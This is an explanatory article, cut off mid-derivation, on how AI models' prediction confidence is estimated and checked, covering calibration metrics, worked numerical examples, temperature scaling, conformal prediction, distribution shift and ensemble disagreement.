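# Estimating and explaining how confident an AI model is in its predictions

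## What a confidence estimate claims and how the claim is checked

Confidence estimation is the part of machine learning that deals with how much to rely on a single prediction of an AI model. Many models give each prediction a confidence, which is a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the probability that the prediction is correct. For example, an image classifier might label a photographed mole harmless with a confidence of 0.93, and a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, might name a capital city and give a confidence of 80%.

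People use confidence estimates to decide what to do with a model's answers. A clinic can pass low-confidence readings to a specialist, and software that runs unattended can stop and ask. Accuracy is little help in these decisions because it describes a whole batch of answers, and the user has to judge a single one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. A user can catch the errors of the model that gives them low confidence, but can't tell the other model's errors from its right answers. The paper also reviews the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and finds no measurement of how well confidence matches accuracy in any of them.

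A confidence value can come from the probabilities a model computes while producing its output, from how much repeated answers agree, or from a number a language model gives when asked (its stated confidence). Checking any of these requires both the confidence value and a verdict on whether the prediction was right. The verdict is clear for multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and code that has to pass a test, but not for free-form advice, where many different answers would be acceptable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this an open research problem.

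### How likely, and why

People often confuse the question of how likely a prediction is to be right with the question of why the model is sure or unsure of it. The answer to the first is a number, which anyone with enough marked answers can test. The answer to the second is an account of causes, such as a blurred patch in the photograph, an unfamiliar word or a gap in the training data. Testing that account takes other evidence, such as whether the confidence changes when the patch is sharpened. A confidence of 0.6 can be accurate even if nobody has explained it, and a plausible explanation can accompany a number that is far too high. A third question is why the model chose this answer over another. Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concerning Uncertainty*, a survey of 46 papers, that the usual explanation methods address this third question but not how reliable the decision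 is.

A phone app that predicts whether the 8:15 bus will be late can be uncertain for different reasons. Two mornings that look identical in the app's records can end differently because of a red light or a passenger looking for change. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and remains however much data anyone collects. If the route opened last week, the app also has hardly any trips to learn from. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and could be reduced by more data or a better model.

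The line between the two is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Most people would call it pure chance, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. What counts as noise therefore depends on what information the analysis includes. More data also reduces uncertainty only if it is the right kind of data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training data comes from one region and the question concerns another. No amount of further data from the old region helps, but a single observation from the new one resolves the uncertainty. Similarly, ten thousand weekday trips may give the app no information about a Sunday timetable that one Sunday's trips would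 reveal. The two kinds are also hard to measure separately. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that estimators of aleatoric uncertainty detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimators do, and concludes that no exact split exists. A single confidence value combines both kinds, but the distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because looking something up can remove ignorance but not noise.

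Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Suppose the app puts the chance of a late bus at 70% on a day when its average is 40%. An attribution might credit rain with 20 of the extra points and the school term with 15, and subtract 5 for a clear-roads report. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, obtain such scores by altering the inputs and recording how the output responds. The scores concern the prediction. If one scores the app's uncertainty in the same way, the ranking can change completely, because heavy rain may make a late bus nearly certain while a missing traffic report, which favours neither outcome, leaves the app unsure. (Some authors, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense included, use "attribution" for tracing an output back to training examples, which is something else.)

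A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a long list of numbers for each token and revises it at each layer, using information from earlier tokens. The list at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Users see only the text, but a researcher with access to the network can also read the hidden states and look for differences between those that precede right and wrong answers.

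### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions and is meaningless for a single one. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a prediction with confidence 0.7 turns out either right or wrong, so its confidence differs from the outcome by either 0.3 or 0.7. If seven out of ten such predictions are right, they are perfectly calibrated.

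Discrimination is how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. A model that gave 0.52 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one would have perfect discrimination but poor calibration. A user who knew this pattern could sort the right answers from the wrong ones without error.

When there are more than two possible answers, calibration can be defined in several ways. The most common definition covers only the answer the model ranks highest. Lane describes two stricter versions, which require the probabilities to be calibrated either separately for each class or jointly across all classes. The stricter versions matter when an unlikely outcome is the dangerous one. A doctor who reads "benign, 0.9" may care most about whether the remaining 0.1 belongs to something harmless or to a fast-growing cancer, and calibration of the top answer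 doesn't guarantee that the probabilities of those alternatives are right.

### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 66 right. It gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 42 are right, and 40 at confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The answers this model gave with 0.6 confidence have an accuracy of 24/40 = 0.60, so their point is on the diagonal. The answers it gave with 0.9 confidence have an accuracy of 42/60 = 0.70, so their point is 0.20 below the diagonal.

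Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence:

ECE = Σ w · |a − c|

The sum is over the groups, where w is a group's share of all predictions, a is its accuracy and c is its average confidence. In this example, the sum is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

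Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

A lower score is better. The 42 right answers at 0.9 confidence add 0.01 each, and the 18 wrong ones add 0.81 each. The 24 right answers at 0.6 confidence add 0.16 each, and the 16 wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 24.6, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.246.

The error is squared so that the expected score is best only when the model's confidence equals its true chance of being right. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model's confidence is c, the expected squared error is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which rearranges to (c − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero only when c equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule, and ECE isn't one.

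The same algebra, group by group, splits the Brier score into three parts. With p for the overall accuracy:

Brier score = Σ w(c − a)² − Σ w(a − p)² + p(1 − p)

- The calibration term, Σ w(c − a)², is 0.6 × 0.20² = 0.024. It is the price of the overconfidence at 0.9.
- Resolution, Σ w(a − p)², measures how far the groups' accuracies lie from the overall 0.66, and it counts in the model's favour. Here it is 0.6 × 0.04² + 0.4 × 0.06² = 0.0024, which is next to nothing.
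- The outcome variance, p(1 − p), is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. It depends only on how many answers were right.

Combining the terms gives the original score: 0.024 − 0.0024 + 0.2244 = 0.246. Lane, who calls the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty, warns that the split is useful only when several predictions share the same confidence. If every value is different, each prediction forms its own group, the last two terms cancel, and the first term, calibration, equals the whole score. Analysts then have to group nearby values, which makes the split approximate.

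AUROC measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = P(right answer higher) + ½ P(tie)

Pairing each of the 66 right answers with each of the 34 wrong ones gives 2,244 pairs. In 672 of these pairs, the right answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.6. In another 1,140, the two confidences are equal, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (672 + 570)/2,244, or about 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

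A more practical test of discrimination is to let the model answer only the cases it is most confident about and count the errors among them. For a threshold t, the error rate is the share of answers with confidence of at least t that are wrong. If the model answers all 100 questions, it gets 34 wrong. With a threshold of 0.9, it answers 60 and gets 18 wrong, or 30%. The user loses 40 answers, 24 of them right, to lower the error rate by four percentage points. With perfect discrimination, the model could have answered 66 questions without an error.

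### The forecaster that always says 0.66

If the answers stay the same, 66 of them right, but every confidence is replaced with 0.66, all the answers fall into one group. That group's accuracy equals its confidence, so ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.2244, which is the outcome variance, since the calibration and resolution terms are zero. AUROC is 0.5 because every pair ties.

| Confidence given to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors among the 60 most confident |
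|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for sixty, 0.6 for forty | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 | 30% |
| 0.7 for the same sixty, 0.6 for forty | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 | 30% |
| 0.66 for all | 0 | 0.2244 | 0.50 | 34% on average, picking at random |

So the constant beats the original model on two measures, even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise criticizes ECE because a classifier that ignores its input can score a perfect zero. The constant also gets a better Brier score, even though that is a proper scoring rule, because the Brier score penalizes both miscalibration and poor discrimination. The original model's overconfidence added 0.024 to its Brier score, ten times the 0.0024 that its weak discrimination subtracted.

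The middle row shows the result of correcting the overconfidence. Lowering each 0.9 to 0.7 removes only the calibration term. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. This is true of any correction that preserves the order, such as temperature scaling of a yes-or-no classifier, a standard way to soften output probabilities. The corrected model now beats the constant, by 0.0024. A model with good discrimination and bad calibration could gain far more from this kind of correction. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found this combination, strong discrimination with high ECE, across several model families.

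A model's Brier score can be compared with that of a constant forecast. If the model's average accuracy is p, forecasting p for every answer gives a Brier score of p(1 − p). If the model's score is higher, and therefore worse, its confidences are, as they stand, less useful than its accuracy figure alone. The comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, because p is known only after the answers are marked, but with a few hundred answers the advantage is tiny. Forecasters often express the result as a Brier skill score, 1 − Brier/(p(1 − p)), which is positive when the model beats the constant forecast. The model in the worked example has a skill score of about −0.10.

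Comparing a model's Brier score with that of a constant forecast at the model's own accuracy can change how good published scores look. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models and asked for a probability with each answer. Its baseline is 0.1875, the score for picking one of four options at random and always stating 25%, and five of the 15 models did worse. This baseline is too lenient for an accurate model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so always stating 82.7% would have scored 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, an improvement of 28%. A human volunteer scored almost the same, 0.105, but with an accuracy of only 70.5%. A constant forecast at that accuracy would have scored 0.208, about twice the volunteer's score. This is only one person, and part of the improvement may have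 come from recognizing the quarter of the questions that were unanswerable by design, which would by itself improve the score considerably. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than a constant forecast at any accuracy p, because that forecast scores p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25.

A model can also score badly because it reported the probability of a different event from the one being scored. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on future events. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive skill score, and GPT-5.2 came last, with a Brier score of 0.433 against 0.24 for the constant forecast. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes". GPT-5.2 gave more than 50% on all but one of the questions, although only 40% of the outcomes were "yes" and its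 own yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time. These figures are consistent only if the model often answered "no" and then reported its confidence in that "no". The scoring would have counted a confident, correct "no" as a large error. It therefore seems unwise to draw conclusions about GPT-5.2's calibration from its score, and the same confusion may have affected the other models' scores to a lesser degree.

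### Bins and sample size

The model in the worked example gave only two confidence values, so the groups for ECE were obvious. Most models give many, so the analyst has to divide the range into bins, and the ECE depends on how the analyst chooses them.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a wide bin. If 36 of the 40 answers at 0.6 were right instead of 24, the model would be overconfident by 0.20 on sixty answers and underconfident by 0.30 on forty, and ECE with two bins would be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24. If all hundred answers were in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.78, and ECE would be 0. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, in general, binning with unlimited data can hide miscalibration but never create it.

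With limited data, narrow bins have the opposite fault and overstate miscalibration. The accuracy of a few answers rarely equals their average confidence exactly, even when the model is perfectly calibrated, and these chance gaps add up because ECE takes absolute values. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the usual estimate is therefore positive for a perfectly calibrated model. For example, such a model with sixty answers at 0.9 and forty at 0.6 would have an average ECE of about 0.04 by chance. If its confidence values varied slightly around 0.9 and 0.6, so that the answers fell into twenty bins of five, the average would rise to about 0.14, which is more than the real miscalibration of 0.12 in the worked example.

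More answers reduce the noise, provided the analyst doesn't add bins at the same rate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of a closely related binned measure, which squares the gaps, fades only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers. It cites a proposal to increase the number of bins in proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so doubling the bins would require eight times as many answers.

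The choice of bins also affects ECE on real models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, measured GPT-5.2 on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. For the same answers and confidences, ECE was 0.082 with 10 bins of equal width, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, but 0.051 with 10 bins that each held the same number of answers. This is partly because the model gave most of its answers one of a few round confidence values, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move many answers into a different bin. Bins with equal numbers of answers tend to be the safer choice, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that they were consistently less biased than bins of equal width. But papers don't follow one convention. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use 10 bins of equal width, *JUCAL* uses 15, and *Know When You're Wrong* uses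 10 with equal numbers of answers, so comparing ECEs from different papers is not a reliable way to rank models.

The Brier score and AUROC avoid the binning problem but not the sampling problem. The worked model's AUROC of 0.55 comes from a difference between 70% accuracy in a group of sixty and 60% in a group of forty. That difference is about one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Evaluators commonly use the bootstrap to estimate this uncertainty. They draw 100 answers at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recompute the score. They do this a thousand times or more and report the range that covers 95% of the results.

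### Errors that cancel between subgroups

Errors can cancel inside a bin even when every answer in it has the same confidence. The forty answers at 0.6 seemed faultless because 24 were right. But suppose twenty of them concern medicine, with 8 right, and twenty concern law, with 16 right. Then 0.6 is too high for someone who asks only medical questions, since 40% of those answers are right, and too low for someone who asks only legal questions, since 80% of those are. The reliability diagram shows neither error because the forty answers together are right 60% of the time, which puts their point exactly on the diagonal.

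ECE can't detect this fault and wouldn't necessarily improve if the model corrected it. If the model had assigned a confidence of 0.4 to the medical questions and 0.8 to the legal ones, ECE would have stayed at 0.12, but the Brier score would have fallen from 0.246 to 0.230, entirely because of better resolution. The constant forecaster is the extreme case of the same fault, because its single confidence value is well calibrated on average but doesn't reflect any difference between questions.

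Finding such errors requires splitting the data by something other than confidence. Lane describes a reliability diagram that divides each bin into two groups of inputs, chosen so that their accuracies differ as much as possible, and plots both. This requires access to the inputs, which the checker may not have. It also requires plenty of data, because in a small bin the search will find a difference even if no real one exists. The procedure is simpler when the subgroup is known beforehand. A hospital that wants to rely on a model's confidence in medical answers can grade a few hundred of them and compute the scores on those, since a good ECE on a general test could hide either of the two cases above.

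## Output probabilities and how they are corrected

Most classifiers produce a confidence value in the last step of their computation. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, so that every value is positive, and divides each value by their total, so that they add up to 1:

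p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(k) is the score of answer k, and the sum is over all possible answers. Suppose a skin classifier gives a photograph the scores 4 for mole, 2 for wart and 0 for melanoma. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 62.99. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the model answers "mole" with a confidence of 0.867.

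Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 104, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 0. The probabilities also always add up to 1, even when none of the answers fits. If someone photographs a shoe, the classifier still divides the probability among mole, wart and melanoma, and one of them may get most of it.

### Tokens, sentences and claims

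A language model runs the same calculation each time it adds a token, with a score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. If the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, its probability can serve as the confidence. For a longer answer, the model's probability for the whole text is the product of the token probabilities, each computed from the text before it, but this product is a poor guide to whether the text is true.

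One problem with multiplying token probabilities is that longer outputs tend to score lower. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.12, and every further token lowers it, even if the addition is true and easy to predict. Analysts often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which stays at 0.9 however many such tokens there are. But the mean measures how predictable the wording is on average. In "The two countries signed the treaty in Vienna in 1864", the year may be a guess, but the predictable words around it keep the mean high.

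The same claim can also be worded in many ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give a probability of 0.4 to "Canberra", 0.3 to "It's Canberra", 0.2 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney". The claim that the capital is Canberra then has a total probability of 0.9, although the third wording alone has only 0.2. For most questions, there are too many wordings to list them all and add up their probabilities.

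Even the complete sum would only be the probability that the model writes the claim. If the training text repeats a popular misconception more often than its correction, predicting that text well can lead the model to give the misconception a high probability.

### Where overconfidence comes from

A classifier with a fixed list of labels avoids the problem of wording, but its probabilities can still be wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a 5-layer design from 1998, had an ECE of 4.85%. A newer, 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53% because its average confidence was far above its accuracy. ECE was between 4% and 10% on most of the datasets in the study. This was surprising because a 2005 study had found neural networks well calibrated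 on yes-or-no tasks.

Part of the explanation is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, this is usually the negative log-likelihood, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If "mole" is correct in the example above, the loss is −ln 0.867 = 0.143. If training doubles the scores to 8, 4 and 0, the probability of "mole" rises to 0.982 and the loss falls to 0.018, although the answer is the same. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by raising the confidence. The network makes more mistakes on new examples, so its confidence on them is too high.

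Guo and colleagues observed this in a training run where the loss on test images rose while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. They also found higher ECE in deeper and wider networks and in networks with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They didn't claim to have shown that these differences caused the overconfidence.

More recent work has found similar patterns. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models are better calibrated early in training or fine-tuning and become overconfident later. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) found overconfidence in seven released models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images. When the researchers trained a confidence component until its loss could go no lower, it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on others.

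But some newer networks are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six image models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, mostly from underconfidence. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had an ECE of only 0.038. So it seems unsafe to assume that a network is overconfident just because it is large and accurate.

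### Training on noise first

In *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, April 2026), Cheon and Paik look for the cause of overconfidence in the state of a network before training. Networks usually start from random weights, which give some classes higher scores than others. Softmax turns these differences into confident predictions, even though the network hasn't learned anything yet.

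*Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2024) describes the remedy. The network first trains on images of pure noise with random labels, both redrawn at every step. The labels are unrelated to the images, so the loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability, 10% each for ten classes. The network then trains on real photographs as usual.

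In the preprint's experiments, networks with two to six layers learned from between 500 and 32,000 photographs in ten classes. Training them on noise beforehand reduced ECE at every depth and data size, most of all in deep networks with little data. In the main comparison, with ten networks of each kind, noise training left no statistically significant gap between average confidence and accuracy. The noise-trained networks were also more accurate, but this doesn't fully explain the improvement in calibration, which remained when Cheon and Paik compared them with ordinary networks of equal accuracy. The noise-trained networks were also less confident about photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of the ten classes.

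In their preprint, Cheon and Paik call random initialization the underlying cause of miscalibration, but their experiments show only that the starting point matters in small networks. Without the noise training, ECE also rose with depth and fell with more data, which fits the explanation based on the loss. Cheon and Paik expect the method to work in large language models but report no test on one. An overconfident starting point also wouldn't explain why ConvNeXt ends up underconfident.

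### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

A developer can also correct the probabilities after training, without changing the network. Platt scaling does this for yes-or-no classifiers. Such a classifier computes one score z and turns it into the probability of "yes" with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is softmax for two answers when one score is fixed at 0. Platt scaling first multiplies the score by a number a and adds a number b:

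q = σ(az + b)

To find a and b, the developer takes labelled examples that the network didn't train on, records its score for each, and searches for the pair that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. Suppose the search finds a = 0.5 and b = −0.3. A score of 2, which used to give a probability of 0.88, now gives σ(0.7) = 0.67. The multiplier makes the probabilities less extreme, and the added number shifts them all towards "no". The shift can change an answer, as it does for a score of 0.4, where the probability falls from 0.60 ("yes") to 0.475 ("no").

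Temperature scaling works for any number of answers and needs only one number, the temperature T. It divides every score by T before applying softmax:

q(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The developer finds T in the same way, by minimizing the negative log-likelihood on held-out examples. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, temperature scaling of a yes-or-no classifier is Platt scaling with the multiplier a = 1/T and b = 0.

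At a temperature of 2, the skin classifier's scores become 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11.

| | Mole | Wart | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Original probability | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Score divided by 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at temperature 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 moves them apart, which corrects underconfidence. Neither changes the ranking of the classes. "Mole" remains the answer at every temperature, so accuracy can't change. (The temperature setting of a chatbot uses the same formula, but there the purpose is to make the choice of tokens more or less varied.)

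With three or more classes, however, temperature scaling can change which of two photographs has the higher confidence. Suppose a second photograph has scores of 1.8, 0 and −6. Its top probability is 0.858, slightly below the first photograph's 0.867. At temperature 2, its top probability is 0.701, above the first photograph's 0.665. The order reverses because the first photograph has two plausible alternative classes that gain probability at the higher temperature, while the second has only one. Temperature scaling can therefore raise or lower AUROC a little.

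Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that computes each new score from a weighted combination of all the old ones, raised ECE to 25.49%. With 100 classes, it has about 10,000 parameters and overfits the small held-out set. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling also worked on the underconfident ConvNeXt, lowering ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. Two methods that fit a flexible curve to the confidences did better in their tests. However, temperature scaling remains the most widely used correction of this kind, according to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026).

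A single temperature can't correct errors that cancel between subgroups. If a classifier is overconfident about blurred photographs and underconfident about sharp ones, any temperature that reduces the error on one group increases it on the other. In the audit of 3D reconstruction models, a similar correction had the same problem. It used two constants for each model and dataset, and it was right for a dataset as a whole but not for single scenes.

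### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a corrected probability, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. This rate is the coverage. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and needs labelled calibration cases that the model didn't train on. With 99 of them, the method works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The result is high when the model did badly. (Other scores are possible.)
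2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the error rate. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. For a new case, compute 1 minus the probability of every possible answer and keep each answer whose result is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80. At temperature 2, the skin classifier's results are 0.335 for mole, 0.755 for wart and 0.910 for melanoma, so the set contains mole and wart. The calibration scores must be computed from probabilities at the same temperature, or the threshold won't apply to the new case.

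The guarantee follows from counting. The new case and the 99 calibration cases make 100 cases, each with a score for its correct answer, though the new case's correct answer isn't yet known. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable, as it is for random draws from a single population, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case it doesn't exceed the threshold and the set contains the correct answer. Ties can only raise this chance.

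The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be calibrated. A poor model can have the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger and less useful. For example, a set with all three labels always contains the correct one but gives the doctor no information.

The 90% is an average over many cases and many possible calibration sets. For roughly two-thirds of possible sets of 99 calibration cases, coverage on future cases will be within about three percentage points of 90%. A more serious limitation is that coverage can differ greatly between kinds of cases. Suppose 2% of the photographs show melanomas and the prediction sets miss every one of them. If the sets contain the right answer for 91.8% of the other photographs, overall coverage is still 90%, but the guarantee does not protect patients with melanoma. Developers can calibrate separately for each class, but they then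 need enough labelled melanomas to set a threshold.

### When the data change

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both rely on labelled examples that resemble the cases the model will later be used on. After a distribution shift, such as a new camera or a different group of patients, the examples no longer resemble those cases. Suppose the classifier was correct on 66% of the photographs to which it gave a confidence of 0.665. If a dirty lens lowers that accuracy to 40%, the same scores still produce a confidence of 0.665, because the formula does not depend on the lens.

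Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the effect on 16 image models that classified satellite and aerial pictures. On two of the datasets, the models pretrained on such pictures had an average ECE of 0.023 on clean images and 0.44 under simulated cloud. Temperature scaling couldn't counteract this loss of calibration. An alternative based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method whose uncertainty usually grows far from the training data, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Averaging several models (an ensemble) didn't solve the problem either. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained so confident that a rule for withholding low-confidence answers let nearly all answers through.

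Temperature scaling can even make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues applied it to EVA, another newer image model, and tested the model on corrupted photographs. At the highest of five levels of corruption, EVA's ECE was 0.034 higher with the correction than without it. Newer models tended to be underconfident on normal photographs. Corruption reduced their accuracy more than their confidence, which brought the two closer together. Temperature scaling had already raised confidence to match accuracy on normal photographs, so confidence was too high once accuracy fell.

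Conformal prediction loses its guarantee because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Suppose the doctor in the melanoma example uses the same system at a specialist clinic where 20% of the photographs show melanomas. The prediction sets still miss every melanoma and cover 91.8% of the other cases, but overall coverage falls to 73%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general mechanism, in which coverage falls below the target when hard cases become more common and rises above it when easy ones do.

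*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) measured a much larger drop in coverage for five models that predict chronic kidney disease. Four met the 90% target on test patients from the original dataset, but all five covered only 21% to 25% of patients in a demonstration sample of hospital records from another source. Picking "ill" or "not ill" at random would have covered half. The researchers intended the test on hospital records as a stress test, so the result is probably not typical. However, *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found the same pattern for methods that predict intervals for numerical quantities. On seven datasets, average coverage was close to the target without a shift, lower under a mild shift and far lower under a severe one, where none of the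 methods that had to answer every case reached the target.

Some repairs are possible if the user knows what has changed. If only the mix of inputs is different, the user can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that this requires each input to have the same chance of each label as before, and the old data to include every kind of input that occurs in the new data. A change in how common each label is, as at the specialist clinic, requires a different weighting. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use the model's own predictions as stand-in labels for the new data. This recovered some of the lost coverage on standard image collections but made the prediction sets larger. Their lower bound on coverage still depends on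 a limit to how far the inputs have shifted, which a user cannot check directly without labels from the new setting.

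## Disagreement between models and between repeated answers

A single model can stay as confident after a distribution shift as it was before, because its output doesn't show how much relevant data it was trained on. Comparing it with a second model can reveal a lack of relevant data. Suppose a developer trains two skin classifiers on the same photographs but starts them from different random weights. Both learn the common kinds of photograph well and give them similar probabilities. But if hardly any training photographs show a mole on tattooed skin, many different rules fit the training data equally well, and each network may learn a different one. Given such a photograph, one network might assign a probability of 0.9 to mole and the other 0.9 to melanoma. Their disagreement shows that the training data didn't determine the answer, which neither output would reveal alone.

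More photographs of tattooed skin would bring the two networks' predictions closer together, so their disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Noise need not make the networks disagree. If experts labelled half of a set of blurred photographs "mole" and the other half "melanoma", both networks would learn to give each label a probability of about 0.5.

### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

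A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that a developer trains separately for the same task. Researchers already used such groups to improve accuracy when *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed them for estimating uncertainty. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Train the same kind of network several times on the same data, with new random starting weights and a new order of examples each time.
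2. Run each new case through all the networks.
3. Average their probabilities to get the prediction, and compare them to measure the disagreement.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues report in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) that ensembles usually have only five to ten members because training takes so much computation. An ensemble this small can easily miss some of the rules that would fit the data.

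Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one trained network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a randomly chosen share of the network's internal values to zero at every step, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Developers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network many times, say 50, with different values set to zero each time. Each run acts like a slightly different network, and the developer averages and compares the 50 outputs as in an ensemble.

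This saves the extra training and memory, but 50 runs take 50 times the computation of one. The runs share one set of learned weights, so they can all repeat a mistake that a separately trained network might not make. The developer chooses the fraction of values set to zero, which partly determines how much the runs disagree.

### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the possible answers:

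H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

It is 0 bits when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers have 0.5 each. For an ensemble of M models, let p(y|m) be the probability that model m gives to answer y, and let q(y) be the average of these probabilities over the models. The total entropy is H(q). Because q is an average, it can also be written with a sum over the models:

H(q) = −(1/M) Σ Σ p(y|m) log₂ q(y)

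The average entropy within the models has the same form, with each model's own probability inside the logarithm:

Average within = −(1/M) Σ Σ p(y|m) log₂ p(y|m)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the disagreement:

Disagreement = (1/M) Σ Σ p(y|m) log₂ [p(y|m) / q(y)]

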